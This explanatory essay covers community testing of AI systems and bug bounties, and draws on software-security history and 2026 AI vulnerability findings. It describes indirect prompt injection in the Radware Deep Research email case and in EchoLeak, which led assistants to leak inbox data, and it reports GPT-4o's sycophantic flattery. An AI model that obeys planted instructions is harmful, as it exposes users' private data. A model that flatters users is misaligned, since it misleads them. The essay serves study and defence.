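# Community testing of AI systems and what cybersecurity teaches about it

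## What is community testing of AI systems?

Community testing is the search for flaws in an AI system by many people outside the company or institute that built it. Participation is open or nearly so, and participants range from professional security researchers to users who happen to notice something odd. In a typical case from 2025, the security firm Radware found that one crafted email could make ChatGPT's Deep Research feature send private data from a user's inbox to a stranger if the user had connected the feature to Gmail. Radware reported the flaw through OpenAI's public reward programme on June 18, and OpenAI had fixed it by early August. A Radware spokesperson told The Record, a cybersecurity news site, that the firm had not seen anyone exploit the flaw.

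Almost every part of that story has a precedent in ordinary software, where companies have paid strangers for bug reports since the 1990s. Advocates of community testing want AI developers to do the same, and to do more of it. But an AI model can go wrong in ways that a web browser cannot, so the terms used in software security have had to be broadened to cover these problems.

### The vocabulary

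The broadest term is *flaw*. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for a common reporting system, defines it as a set of conditions or behaviours that allow the violation of a policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects, whether or not the policy is written down. Unwritten policies matter because no developer can list in advance everything an assistant should not do. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) reports that people testing the speech mode of OpenAI's model GPT-4o in 2024 noticed that it sometimes answered in an imitation of the user's voice. This was a flaw even though nobody had attacked the model.

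A *vulnerability* is a flaw that an attacker could exploit. An *incident* is an event that has already caused harm, loss or a breach of policy. Radware found a vulnerability, and as far as anyone knows, it led to no incident. Longpre and colleagues define both "vulnerability" and "hazard" as conditions that may lead to an incident, and note that security professionals favour "vulnerability" while safety engineers favour "hazard".

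*Red teaming* means trying to make a system fail in order to learn how it fails. Red teamers may look for a *jailbreak*, an input that makes a model break its safety rules, for instance by answering a request it should refuse. A universal jailbreak works across many requests.

*Prompt injection* is harder to define. In the direct form, an attacker types instructions into the system that override those of its developer. In the indirect form, the attacker hides instructions in material that the system will later take in, such as a web page or an email. Radware's attack was indirect. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), a case study of a similar flaw in Microsoft's office assistant, explains why such attacks are so hard to prevent. Older software accepts data in a fixed format, so a programmer can check that it contains no commands. A language model receives both instructions and data as free-form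 text, any of which may act as an instruction, and no equally strict check exists for ordinary prose. The boundary between prompt injection and jailbreaks is unclear, and *EchoLeak* counts a famous ChatGPT jailbreak as an example of prompt injection. A useful test is the user's role, since the user normally writes a jailbreak to get around the developer's rules but is the victim of an indirect injection.

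Injection matters most for an *AI agent*, a system in which a model can use tools to browse, send messages, edit files or run code, often over many steps with little supervision. An agent that follows a planted instruction can leak the contents of a mailbox, while a chatbot that does so gives a bad answer.

A *bug bounty* is a standing offer to pay outsiders for reports of flaws within a stated scope. Many organisations hire a platform such as Bugcrowd or HackerOne to run theirs. Reports need *triage*, which means sorting them by whether they are valid, how severe they are and who must act. Even experts can disagree about severity. Microsoft scored the flaw that Reddy and Gujral studied 9.3 on the industry's ten-point scale, which counts as critical, while the US National Vulnerability Database scored it 7.5, which counts as high (*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM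 Agent Systems*, 2026).

Under *coordinated disclosure*, the finder reports a flaw privately to those who can fix it and publishes after an agreed time. The security company Aim, which discovered the Microsoft flaw, reported it in January 2025. Microsoft deployed a fix in May, so the flaw was already closed when the public learned of it on June 11, as Reddy and Gujral point out. The time to a fix varies widely. In January 2026, Anthropic fixed the core of a flaw in a coding tool within four days and paid the finder a bounty, according to The Hacker News' *Claude Code GitHub Action Flaw Let One Malicious Issue Hijack Repositories* (2026). A different flaw in Microsoft's Copilot, reported in December 2025, stayed open until mid-August 2026, according to the researchers who found it and spoke to TechRadar for *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* (2026).

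### Three things that "open" can mean

People who call for open testing of AI may mean any of three things, and an argument for one often doesn't support the others.

Open participation means that outsiders can join in without the developer picking them one by one. OpenAI's bounty programme is an example. Radware tested an entirely closed model and needed only an account and an inbox to experiment on.

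Open-source test tools are programs whose code anyone may read, use and change. Garak, which the chip company NVIDIA maintains, sends a model large numbers of test inputs and scores the replies. The reporting system that Longpre and colleagues built is also open source. It asks the finder a short series of questions and produces a report in a standard format that several developers and incident registries can process. A developer's staff may run tools like these privately, so the use of an open-source tool does not show who did the testing.

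Open access to the model usually means *open weights*. A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers set during training, and if the developer publishes them, anyone with suitable hardware can run, inspect and alter the model without permission. *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists past assessments by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, and marks most of them as partnerships with the developer. Those of DeepSeek and Qwen, two Chinese families of open-weight models, are labelled "No company involvement". METR did these assessments alone, so participation was not open even though the models were.

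Outside testers need infrastructure as well as permission, and published weights do little for those who lack the infrastructure to use them. When OpenAI was preparing its open-weight model, gpt-oss, it ran experiments to find out how dangerous the model could become if a malicious user retrained it. It asked outside assessors to review these experiments rather than run their own, because few organisations outside the big laboratories have the infrastructure for experiments on that scale. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) gives this reasoning and adds that the reviewers' comments led to changes in the procedure.

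Open-source software usually has all three kinds of openness: the code is public, so are most of the tools, and anyone can submit a report or a fix. Claims about "openness" in AI that cite the record of open-source software therefore need to distinguish between these kinds before they can be tested.

### Who does the testing

A developer's own staff have the most access to a model, because they can examine any version at any stage of training and trade secrets don't restrict them. But they are paid by the company whose product they are judging. Ahmad and colleagues, writing for OpenAI, give this as one reason to bring in outsiders, who can reduce "real or perceived conflicts of interest". Another reason is that outsiders can bring knowledge of medicine, law or the politics of a particular region that no single company has in-house.

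Invited outsiders work under a contract. For GPT-4o, OpenAI recruited more than 100 people from 29 countries, who together spoke 45 languages, and gave them successive versions of the model from March to June 2024. Specialist organisations can get more access. Some have tested early versions with fewer safeguards, and some have been able to read the reasoning a model writes before it answers. In exchange, they sign non-disclosure agreements, and OpenAI reviews and approves what they publish. OpenAI offers to pay every assessor, and payment never depends on the result. METR, one of the assessors, accepts no payment but does accept access and free use of the models.

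In the autumn of 2026, some outside evaluators began working inside AI companies. Anthropic set out the idea in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Evaluators would work within the company, with access comparable to an employee's, and could observe a model's development and question the people building it. Anthropic conceded that there were not yet any standards for what such evaluators should see, or a settled way to fund them. In October, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR had begun to receive such access. OpenAI followed in November with a pilot involving METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce, described in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo's part involves six people for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

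People disagree about how independent these arrangements are. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the research group Nightingale, complained that OpenAI's assessors had very narrow scopes, that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees, and that "nobody has access to internal Slack", the company's messaging system. OpenAI replied that assessors could ask to speak to more employees and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports both sides. Companies may also restrict what assessors publish. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe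 what was missing, which is much better than publishing nothing, but outside readers cannot check the reasoning.

Independent outsiders choose their own targets and, unless they want a bounty or have agreed to other terms, need nobody's approval to publish. But they can generally examine only what any customer can. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that this has one advantage, since only the released product shows all the safeguards working together, including account monitoring and rule enforcement. The drawback is that the public is already using the product by the time outsiders test it.

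One persistent person can find flaws in many systems this way. Willison's *The Summer of Johann* lists the flaws that the researcher Johann Rehberger published on successive days in August 2025, in tools from OpenAI, Anthropic and the coding company Cursor. When many people search for flaws, some will find the same ones. Another researcher, Elad Beber, had independently reported the Anthropic flaw.

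| Testers | Access | Independence | Numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's staff | Any version, at any stage | Low: the developer employs them and controls publication | As many as the developer assigns |
| Invited outsiders under contract | Often unreleased versions; sometimes reasoning, training processes and staff | Partial: separate employer, but confidentiality terms and review or redaction | From a team of six (Apollo Research) to over 100 people (GPT-4o) |
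| Independent outsiders | The released product, and the weights if published | High, though bounty rules bind those who want payment | From one person to thousands |

Community testing relies mainly on the people in the bottom row. It also includes contests and public exercises where the developer or an organiser sets the rules but lets almost anyone enter.

### From open source to AI contests

In the 1990s, it became more common for software developers to let strangers inspect their work. Linus Torvalds released the core of the Linux operating system in 1991 and accepted corrections from volunteers over the internet. This way of working gave rise to "Linus's law", the claim that with enough people looking, every bug is easy for someone. Netscape offered cash for bugs found in a test version of its web browser in 1995. It published the browser's source code in 1998, and that year a group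 of programmers chose the term "open source".

Bounties took longer to catch on. In 2005 the security company TippingPoint began buying vulnerabilities from independent researchers and passing them to the software's makers, which created a lawful market. Mark Kuhr, who co-founded the testing company Synack in 2013, told Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, that the idea of bounties had "freaked out many executives". In August 2021 the magazine cited a list of more than 700 active programmes. By then Google alone had paid nearly $30 million to more than 2,000 researchers for over 11,000 bugs.

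The US Department of Defense helped make the practice respectable in 2016, when it invited hackers to attack some of its public websites in a pilot called Hack the Pentagon. The first report came in 13 minutes after the start. A Department of Defense record lists 1,410 participants and 1,189 reports, of which 138 were valid and unique. Ash Carter, then defence secretary, said in remarks published by Harvard's Belfer Center that a little over 250 people had submitted reports. So more than four in five participants reported nothing, and nearly nine in ten reports were invalid or duplicates. HackerOne, which hosted the pilot, screened the reports. According to the U.S. Digital Service's *Identifying Security Vulnerabilities in Department of Defense Websites*, the pilot cost $150,000, about half of which went to the hackers. The total cost was roughly $1,100 for each valid, unique report.

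AI developers began to copy these methods in the 2020s. In 2021 Twitter offered a bounty for evidence of bias in its image-cropping algorithm, and OpenAI has brought in external red teams since it launched the image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022. The first large public test of chatbots took place in August 2023 at DEF CON, a hacker convention in Las Vegas, where visitors tried out models from several companies. In 2025 the security company Gray Swan ran contests that paid entrants for making AI agents break their rules.

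## Does software become safer when more people look for its flaws?

Bounties, contests and published source code all rest on the idea that outsiders will find flaws the developer missed and so make the software safer. Outsiders certainly find flaws, but it is harder to establish that the software ends up safer. If a program has thousands of flaws, removing a hundred barely hinders an attacker, who needs only one. Researchers have argued about this since 2004, mostly using the records of operating systems, and in 2026 AI systems added a large and awkward body of new evidence.

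### Linus's law in two forms

The programmer Eric Raymond wrote in *Release Early, Release Often*, a chapter of *The Cathedral and the Bazaar*, that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow." This is the informal version of Linus's law. Raymond's fuller version is that if enough people test early versions of a program and help develop it, they will pin down almost every problem quickly, and the fix will be obvious to one of them.

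The short form makes most readers think of people reading code, but the full form is about testers and co-developers, and many testers never look at the code. They use the program and report when it breaks. Microsoft's *Linus's Law aka "Many Eyes Make All Bugs Shallow"*, a blog post written while Windows Vista was in testing, concluded that the law also covers closed software if enough people test it. More than a million people had tested one update to Windows XP before its release. Microsoft had an obvious interest in this interpretation, but it reads Raymond correctly.

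Raymond also explained why the method should work. People who hunt for bugs have to talk to whoever coordinates the project but hardly at all to each other, so a project can add more of them without needing too many meetings. They also bring different tools and habits, so a bug that baffles nearly everyone may be easy for the one person with the right background. Torvalds corrected Raymond's first draft, saying that the person who finds a problem is often not the person who understands it, and that finding it is "the bigger challenge".

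Raymond's main evidence was that Linux worked. He argued that with so many people changing it, the system would have collapsed under hidden bugs if Linus's law were false. That is reasonable evidence about crashes and malfunctions, which users run into by accident. But a security flaw may never appear in normal use, because triggering it takes an input that no honest user would send. A million ordinary users may therefore find very few security flaws.

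### Heartbleed

The standard counterexample is Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, the open-source library that encrypts the traffic of a large share of websites. A version released in March 2012 contained a mistake in a small feature that lets two computers check that their connection is still open. One computer sends a short message with its length, and the other sends the message back. OpenSSL did not check that the stated length was true. Anyone who overstated the length received whatever came next in the server's memory, which could include passwords and encryption keys.

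The flaw became public in April 2014, a little over two years later. It affected about 18% of all websites that use encrypted connections, according to *Given Enough Money, All Bugs Are Shallow*, a post on the programmer's blog Coding Horror. The security expert Bruce Schneier, quoted in Datamation, rated it an 11 on a scale of 1 to 10.

Anyone could have read the faulty lines during those two years, but hardly anyone with the right skills read them carefully. Companies all over the world depended on OpenSSL, yet only one developer worked on it full time, and each company could assume that someone else had checked the code. Microsoft's post had pointed out years earlier that being able to inspect code does not mean anyone inspects it. Users were not going to find the flaw by accident either, because ordinary browsing never triggered it.

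In an essay excerpted in Schneier on Security's *Dan Geer on Heartbleed and Software Monocultures* (2014), security expert Dan Geer thought the public would never have learned of the Heartbleed flaw if OpenSSL had been closed-source, but also that openness had proved "no talisman against error".

Heartbleed does not quite refute Linus's law, because Raymond never specified how many people must examine the code. His defenders can blame any surviving flaw on too few people looking, which is a weakness of the law. A better test is whether flaws become rarer in a program as people keep searching it.

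### Rescorla's case against looking

In 2004 the security engineer Eric Rescorla argued in *Is finding security holes a good idea?* that searching for software flaws might do no measurable good and might even do harm. He began by describing two possible histories of a flaw.

When a well-meaning researcher finds a flaw, the developer publishes a fix. Attackers learn about the flaw from the announcement and break into machines whose owners have not installed the fix yet. In 2004 many machines stayed unprotected for months. When an attacker finds the flaw first, they exploit it in secret until somebody notices and the developer publishes a fix. Other attackers then learn about the flaw and break into unprotected machines, as in the first case. The harm is therefore greater when an attacker finds the flaw first, by exactly the damage done in secret.

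Now take a researcher who has just found a flaw that nobody else knows about. Reporting it brings on the public phase for certain. Keeping quiet costs nothing unless an attacker later finds the same flaw, in which case users suffer both phases. If *p* is the chance of that happening, reporting reduces the expected damage only when:

*p* × (secret damage + public damage) > public damage

If the secret phase does a quarter as much damage as the public one, reporting is worthwhile only when *p* is above 80%. If the secret phase does four times as much damage, *p* only has to be above 20%. Rescorla expected the secret phase to do less damage than the public one, because few attackers would know about the flaw and heavy use would soon reveal it.

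To estimate *p*, he assumed that people find flaws in no particular order. The chance that anyone finds a given flaw during the program's life then equals the share of all its flaws that people ever find. If people find most of the flaws, *p* is high, and reports should become rarer as the program ages because fewer flaws remain to be found. If they find only a small fraction, *p* is close to zero and reports keep arriving at the same pace. Estimating *p* therefore bears on both of the usual reasons for looking for flaws, that it leaves fewer in the program and that it finds ones attackers would soon have found themselves.

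Rescorla took his data from ICAT, a public index of vulnerabilities run by the US standards agency NIST. He followed Windows NT 4.0, Solaris 2.5.1, FreeBSD 4.0 and Red Hat Linux 7.0, which had between 39 and 111 vulnerabilities each. He fitted a straight line and an exponential curve to the data for each system, and neither showed a significant decline in reports for any of them. Another statistical test showed a decline only at the very end of each series, and he set it aside because the data there were least complete. Ozment and Schechter (2006), in *Milk or Wine*, summarise his findings as no convincing decline in three of four operating systems. They list the fourth as Red Hat Linux 6.2, for which reports fell but Rescorla had pointed to confounding factors.

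He also sorted 1,391 vulnerabilities by the year in which they entered the software. Of the four years he tested, only 1999 showed a clear decline in the rate at which its vulnerabilities were found. Even when he pooled all the data in a way that exaggerated any decline, the half-life of a vulnerability was about two and a half years.

Rescorla then considered the case where the pool of flaws does shrink slowly and attackers would eventually find them all. Not reporting flaws might still be better, because most people would rather suffer damage later than now, a preference economists express as a discount rate. At a rate of 3% a year, reporting a flaw is worthwhile only if discovery by an attacker does at least 12% more damage than discovery by a researcher. At 12% a year, the figure is 52%. He thought both differences in damage unlikely.

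Rescorla's argument is stronger than its conclusion suggests. People who report flaws generally assume that attackers would have found them, and he was right to ask for evidence. But his calculations depend on slow patching, and he noted that automatic updates, which have since become common, would make disclosure look more attractive. He also left out research into new kinds of flaw and into automated ways of finding them, either of which he thought might well be worthwhile. He admitted that his data were in "quite bad shape". People who reported a vulnerability often tested only recent versions of the program, so nobody could be sure how old the vulnerability was.

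### What the OpenBSD records show

Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter, then at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, set out to get better dates. They chose OpenBSD, an open-source operating system whose developers have long put security first. If even OpenBSD showed no decline, they reasoned, less careful projects presumably wouldn't either. But a decline in OpenBSD may not carry over to software whose developers care less about security.

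OpenBSD's developers keep a public record of every change to the code. Ozment and Schechter searched that record by hand to find the release that introduced each vulnerability and the change that removed it. They counted 140 vulnerabilities between May 1998 and November 2005, of which 87 were already present in the first release they studied. Those 87 are the best test of whether finding flaws leaves fewer to find, because later changes to the code could not add to them.

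Reports of these older vulnerabilities fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second, a statistically significant drop. Ozment and Schechter also tried seven models that engineers use to predict failures, and one fitted the data acceptably. In that model, the expected time between reports of old flaws rose from 20 days at the start of the study to 42 days at the end. The model also implied that searchers had found about two-thirds of the old flaws, leaving roughly 40. That estimate is weakly supported because only one of the seven models fitted, but the downward trend in reports does not depend on it.

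The number of undiscovered old vulnerabilities was therefore falling, but slowly. Their median lifetime was at least 2.6 years from the 1998 release, and the true figure must be higher because the data exclude flaws that nobody had found by 2005. New releases had not replaced most of the code, since at least 61% of the lines in the last version were unchanged since the first.

### Counting reports without counting searchers

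Rescorla and his critics both worked from counts of reported flaws, which depend on how hard people look as well as on how many flaws remain. If 1,000 hours of searching yield 40 flaws one year and 4,000 hours yield another 40 the next, the count stays flat even though finding each flaw took four times as much searching, on average. If the best searchers get bored and move on to a newer program, the count for the old one falls even though it has as many flaws as before.

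Nobody in this debate could correct for differences in search effort. Rescorla's only measure of effort was the number of vulnerabilities found, which was what he was trying to explain. Ozment and Schechter point out that reports do not record how many people looked, how long they spent or how good they were. In their own data, the code that was new in OpenBSD 2.4 had 33 reported vulnerabilities per million lines, against fewer than 9 for the original code. The new code may have been worse, or it may have been searched harder, because the release added encryption software, where vulnerability hunters like to look. Bounty programmes keep better records of who takes part, and researchers who studied 35 of them tried to measure what each extra person contributes, as discussed later.

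Vulnerability counts also leave out severity. During the study, OpenBSD's developers added protections that make certain memory errors harder to exploit. Such an error still counts as one vulnerability even if it has become nearly useless to an attacker, so the system may be much safer than the decline in reports suggests.

### When two people find the same flaw

Rescorla also doubted whether attackers would have found the same flaws. Ozment tested this in *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* (2005), using the bulletins in which Microsoft announces security fixes and thanks the people who reported the flaws. From 2002 to 2004, Microsoft credited outside finders for 182 vulnerabilities. Ozment checked public reports and wrote to the finders to rule out cases where they had worked together. He confirmed that 14 of the 182 vulnerabilities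 (7.7%) had been found independently by at least two people. In one case, three people reported the same flaw within nine weeks.

This is probably an undercount. A second finder could appear only between the first report and the fix, usually a few weeks or months, because the flaw then became public. Microsoft may not have credited everyone who reported a flaw. And attackers, whose finds matter most to the argument, do not report them.

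Ozment disproved Rescorla's assumption that rediscovery is rare enough to ignore, but he did not show that reporting flaws is worthwhile. A 7.7% chance of rediscovery is well below both thresholds in the example above, though it covers only a short period. If the same chance applied afresh every three months, the total chance would reach about 60% over three years. That estimate is on the high side, because several people find the easy flaws early on, while the hard ones may go unfound for years.

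Ozment's explanation of why people rediscover the same flaws is more useful than the percentage. People use the same tools and concentrate on the small part of a program that its security depends on. When someone publishes a new type of flaw, others look for it in other software, and when someone shows that a neglected kind of software has many flaws, others rush to examine it. Between August and October 2004, for example, researchers published 22 vulnerabilities in software libraries that handle images. Heartbleed also fits the pattern. Nobody reported it for two years, and then researchers at Google and at the Finnish company Codenomicon found it independently in the spring of 2014.

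If people find flaws this way, Rescorla's assumption that they find them in random order is wrong, and no single value of *p* applies to every flaw. Several people, some of whom may be criminals, are likely to find a flaw within months if a popular new tool can detect it. An obscure flaw in software that few people examine may go undiscovered for decades.

### Old flaws, new searchers

Some of those obscure flaws came to light in the spring of 2026. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe using a new Anthropic model to search widely used open-source programs. They gave the model a program and its source code on an isolated machine, with a prompt of roughly one paragraph asking it to find a vulnerability. They ran many copies at once, each on a different file, partly to avoid finding the same bug hundreds of times.

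In OpenBSD, one of the programs, the model found a 27-year-old flaw that would have let a stranger crash any machine that answered ordinary internet connections. The flaw was in a feature that helps computers resend lost data, and it combined two mistakes. One was harmless by itself. The other could do damage only if a certain number was both very low and very high, which can happen because computer arithmetic wraps around when numbers get too large. Careful readers could easily have missed it. Finding the flaw took a thousand runs, which cost less than $20,000 in total and produced several dozen other findings.

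OpenBSD added that feature in 1998, the year Ozment and Schechter's data begin. The flaw was therefore in the code for nearly all of the period they studied and for another two decades after it, in a system famous for its developers' attention to security.

The flaw was less serious than the headlines implied. OpenBSD (2026) issued the fix on March 25, two weeks before Anthropic's announcement, and said the flaw "could crash the kernel", the core of the system. A crash is a nuisance, but it does not give attackers access to the system. Michael Plura wrote in *OpenBSD 7.9*, an article for the German technology site heise, that the fix took three lines of code and that attackers had probably never used the flaw.

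A second case, in the video software FFmpeg, is harder to reconcile with Linus's law. Researchers have fed FFmpeg millions of randomly generated files to see what makes it crash, a technique called fuzzing, and have written papers on how to do this well. The model nevertheless found a flaw that had been there for 16 years. It appeared only when a single video frame contained 65,536 separate pieces, and real videos use a handful. Unlike Heartbleed, which went unnoticed because few people looked, this flaw was missed despite a great deal of scrutiny, none of it likely to hit on that number.

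Anthropic also presented a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD that allowed an attacker to take over a machine remotely. The critical blog flyingpenguin objected that FreeBSD had already fixed the flaw by then and that an earlier Claude model had found it. The objection matters for judging the new model's abilities, but whichever model found the flaw, human searchers had missed it.

The largest set of flaws came from Linux, the system from which Raymond drew his law. In November 2026, OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* reported that a single automated run had confirmed 948 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel and written patches for them. All were of one type, which lets someone with limited access to a machine take full control of it. The run cost $1.2 million, or about $1,270 per vulnerability.

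These results bear out Rescorla's suspicion that years of searching had left a great many flaws in place. But people found 140 vulnerabilities in OpenBSD in seven and a half years, and they found the old ones at a falling rate, so the blog Open Source Security went too far in April when it concluded that nobody had been reading the code at all. The rate could fall while many flaws remained if searchers deplete only the flaws that their own methods can reach. OpenBSD's searchers were running short of flaws that people could find with the tools of 2005. Ozment had warned in his 2005 paper that a new technique breaks the assumptions of the statistical models, because it exposes flaws that earlier searchers had no real chance of finding. On this view, we can infer little about the flaws an AI model can reach from the estimate that two-thirds of OpenBSD's old flaws had been found. OpenAI likewise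 found that stronger models find more vulnerabilities, so the next model may find more flaws even where the last one seemed to have found them all.

Rescorla's advice to keep quiet holds up much less well. It assumed that attackers were unlikely to find the same flaw, which becomes hard to believe once anyone can rent a capable model for a few thousand dollars. Copies of the same model also tend to find the same flaws, so Anthropic's team had to spread theirs across different files. Linux may already show some overlap. Fadilpašić (2026) reports in *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel security issues*, a TechRadar article, that about a third of the flaws OpenAI found were being publicly discussed. If other people had raised those flaws first, rediscovery is now several times more common than in Ozment's bulletins. For the time being, *p* also depends on who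 has access to the best models. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to a limited group at first, to give defenders a head start.

AI searches could supply the measure of effort that the earlier studies lacked, because the model, number of attempts and price of each run are known. Someone could repeat a search on the corrected code with the same model and budget and see how much less it finds. The OpenBSD and Linux figures each come from one campaign, so they show that there were many flaws to find, but not how fast that number is falling.

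A flaw is still dangerous after a model finds it. In April, the developers responsible had fully fixed fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities that Carlini and colleagues had collected, partly because people were checking the most serious reports by hand before sending them on. OpenAI wrote in November that Linux's maintainers were patching quickly, but many smaller projects have only one or two volunteers to handle large numbers of AI-written reports. For old open-source code in 2026, fixing a problem is often harder than finding it, whereas Torvalds thought that finding a problem was harder than understanding and fixing it.

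## Why test AI systems this way, and where does the comparison with software fail?

Outsiders found many flaws in old software that its developers had missed, and advocates of community testing expect them to do the same for AI. Shayne Longpre makes this case in *In-House Evaluation is Not Enough*, a talk about joint work with experts from universities, industry and civil society. Longpre estimates that general-purpose AI systems reach about a billion people, and argues that no company's own testers can cover everything those people do with them. If anyone may report a flaw, doctors, lawyers and speakers of many languages can each check the answers they understand best. Outsiders are also more independent of the developer, and Longpre and colleagues' paper on FLARE-AI adds the advantage of "greater speed and throughput". Longpre calls in-house and outside testing complementary.

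### Languages, professions and uses

Longpre thinks companies probably lack a fluent tester for every language their users speak. That is a guess, and the testers OpenAI recruited for GPT-4o spoke 45 languages between them. There is better evidence that it matters who reads the answers. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports a test that government AI institutes from Singapore, Japan, Kenya and elsewhere ran on two older open-weight models in ten languages. In most respects the models were only slightly less safe in other languages than in English, with overall scores within about 10–15%. Jailbreaks were the exception, and in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili at least one model handled only about half of those prompts acceptably.

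The institutes also had a third AI model mark the answers, which is much cheaper than paying people to do it. Its marks differed from the human ones for 18.9% of the Japanese answers and 15% of the Telugu ones. In the most common kind of disagreement, the AI model passed an answer that opened with a warning but then gave harmful help. A company that relies on automatic marking will miss flaws that a competent speaker would catch. But the speakers in this test worked with government institutes and followed a common guide, so the results support recruiting speakers of more languages, but not necessarily opening testing to everyone.

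The evidence on professions is similar. *Red Teaming Large Language Models for Healthcare* (Balazadeh, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) describes a workshop in August 2024 where 46 people, 18 of them with clinical backgrounds, spent about two hours asking four models questions a clinician might realistically ask. They collected 32 prompts that led to potentially harmful answers. In one, a group asked which of two patients should have priority for a liver transplant, but gave a severity score for only one of them. The model assumed a lower score for the other and ranked the patients accordingly. Someone who had never worked with such scores could easily have accepted the answer. However, the developers' own staff didn't do the same exercise, so the workshop can't show how many of these flaws they would have missed.

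The best-documented case involving the range of uses is OpenAI's mistake in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT flatter its users, encourage their anger and urge them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the automated tests had looked good and the small group of users who tried the update had liked it. The company finished releasing it on a Friday, and by Sunday the problem was obvious.

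This is weaker evidence for the value of large numbers of people than it looks, because some of OpenAI's in-house testers had already said that the model felt slightly off. The company released it anyway because the trial users were happy. Users' thumbs-up ratings, which OpenAI had begun to use in training, had probably made the flattery worse. A developer needs some people who are looking for flaws, because those who are enjoying a product are not looking for them.

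### Independence and speed

Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues' *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) is the largest study of what developers and outsiders each report. They collected 186 reports that developers had published with new models and 248 later sources, most of them by outsiders. They scored each from 0 to 3 for how much detail it gave on seven subjects, including bias, privacy and environmental cost. Developers averaged 0.77 and outsiders 2.64. One of the developers' employees they interviewed said that companies avoided reporting on the environment because they "don't want to make themselves look bad".

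The gap in scores probably exaggerates the difference. The researchers found outside studies by searching for these subjects, so outsiders who had ignored a subject were less likely to appear in the sample, while developers who had ignored it scored zero. The scores also measure how fully people reported their tests, not how good the tests were. And outsiders can't replace developers on every subject, because only the developer knows how much it spent on training or whom it paid to label the data. Still, the interviews and the scores both suggest that companies say less about subjects that could embarrass them.

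Taking part in a test does not make someone independent, though. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) describes a joint exercise in 2025 for which Kenyan researchers wrote new tasks about fraud and phishing and translated test material into Kiswahili. Singapore and the United Kingdom led the testing, and there is no record of Kenya running the models itself. In the twelve African projects the paper covers, evaluators were at most partly independent when they designed a test but did not control the computers, money or model access it depended on. Many members of a crowd are in the same position, since they test through an account that the developer can close.

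Of the reasons for community testing, speed has the least evidence. Longpre and colleagues do not measure it, and they leave the effect of their own system on reporting rates and triage to future research. A thousand people will plausibly find a flaw sooner than ten will, but the developer also has to read their reports, and a flaw found quickly may still take months to fix.

### How flaws in AI differ from bugs in software

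Even if outside testers are useful, the methods that organise them in software security may not suit AI. AI systems differ from other software in several ways, some of which make a crowd of testers more useful and some less.

Unlike most conventional software, an AI model can be addressed in ordinary language, and a small change of wording can change its answer. In the clinicians' workshop, a group told GPT-4o that it was a surgeon specialising in joint replacement and described an elderly patient with knee pain. The model recommended a knee replacement, although her symptoms suggested sciatica or another condition that the operation would not help. The workshop's organisers thought the surgeon's speciality had probably skewed the answer. Conventional software can also receive a vast range of inputs, but fuzzing can try millions of them automatically. Random words would not have exposed the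 bad advice about the knee. Testers need realistic questions, and people with different jobs and backgrounds ask different ones. This is the comparison's best argument for using a crowd, although the variety of possible questions also means that testing can never be complete.

An AI model may also refuse a request once and grant it the next time. Developers usually build some randomness into how a model chooses its words, and *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) cites research showing that answers vary even when the prompt, the model and its settings stay the same. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) found that testing each prompt only once misclassified 7.6% of prompts as safe or unsafe, and it recommends at least three attempts per prompt.

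Three attempts are enough to sort most prompts but not to find rare failures. If a prompt produces a harmful answer with probability *q* each time, the chance of seeing at least one in *n* independent attempts is:

1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ

If a prompt triggers a flaw 1% of the time, testers have a 63% chance of seeing it at least once in 100 attempts and a 95% chance in 300. Finding such a flaw takes many attempts but not necessarily many people, since one person can run a program that repeats the prompt. Low failure rates also make reports harder to check, because a developer who tries a reported prompt once and gets a refusal may reject a real flaw.

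Software engineers know a milder version of this problem, since they can correct an intermittent bug once they find its cause. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) points out that large software systems can seem to behave unpredictably even though software failures have systematic causes, such as two processes changing the same data at the same moment.

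When a video program crashes, everyone agrees that it has a bug, but there is often no specification to test an AI model against. In one prompt from the multilingual test, a user with a lock of a named man's hair asked whether they could use it for a DNA test. The model explained what condition the hair had to be in and suggested asking a lawyer. The AI judge accepted the answer because it was factual and contained a warning, while the human reviewer rejected it because it seemed to encourage the test. The institutes had a written rule against helping people disclose private information, but somebody still had to decide whether this answer broke it. Such decisions also depend on the reviewers' surroundings. The Cantonese reviewers applied the laws and customs of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada, so some prompts meant to test misuse no longer did.

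A crowd can help because people notice problems that nobody thought to forbid. Their reports are harder to triage than reports of software crashes, since a developer can't settle them by checking whether the program crashed, and Vij and colleagues found that annotators sometimes changed their minds when they saw the same prompt again. A clear rule isn't enough either, because a developer may not test whether the model follows it. OpenAI's published guidelines for its models already discouraged flattery in April 2025, but none of the company's pre-release tests measured it.

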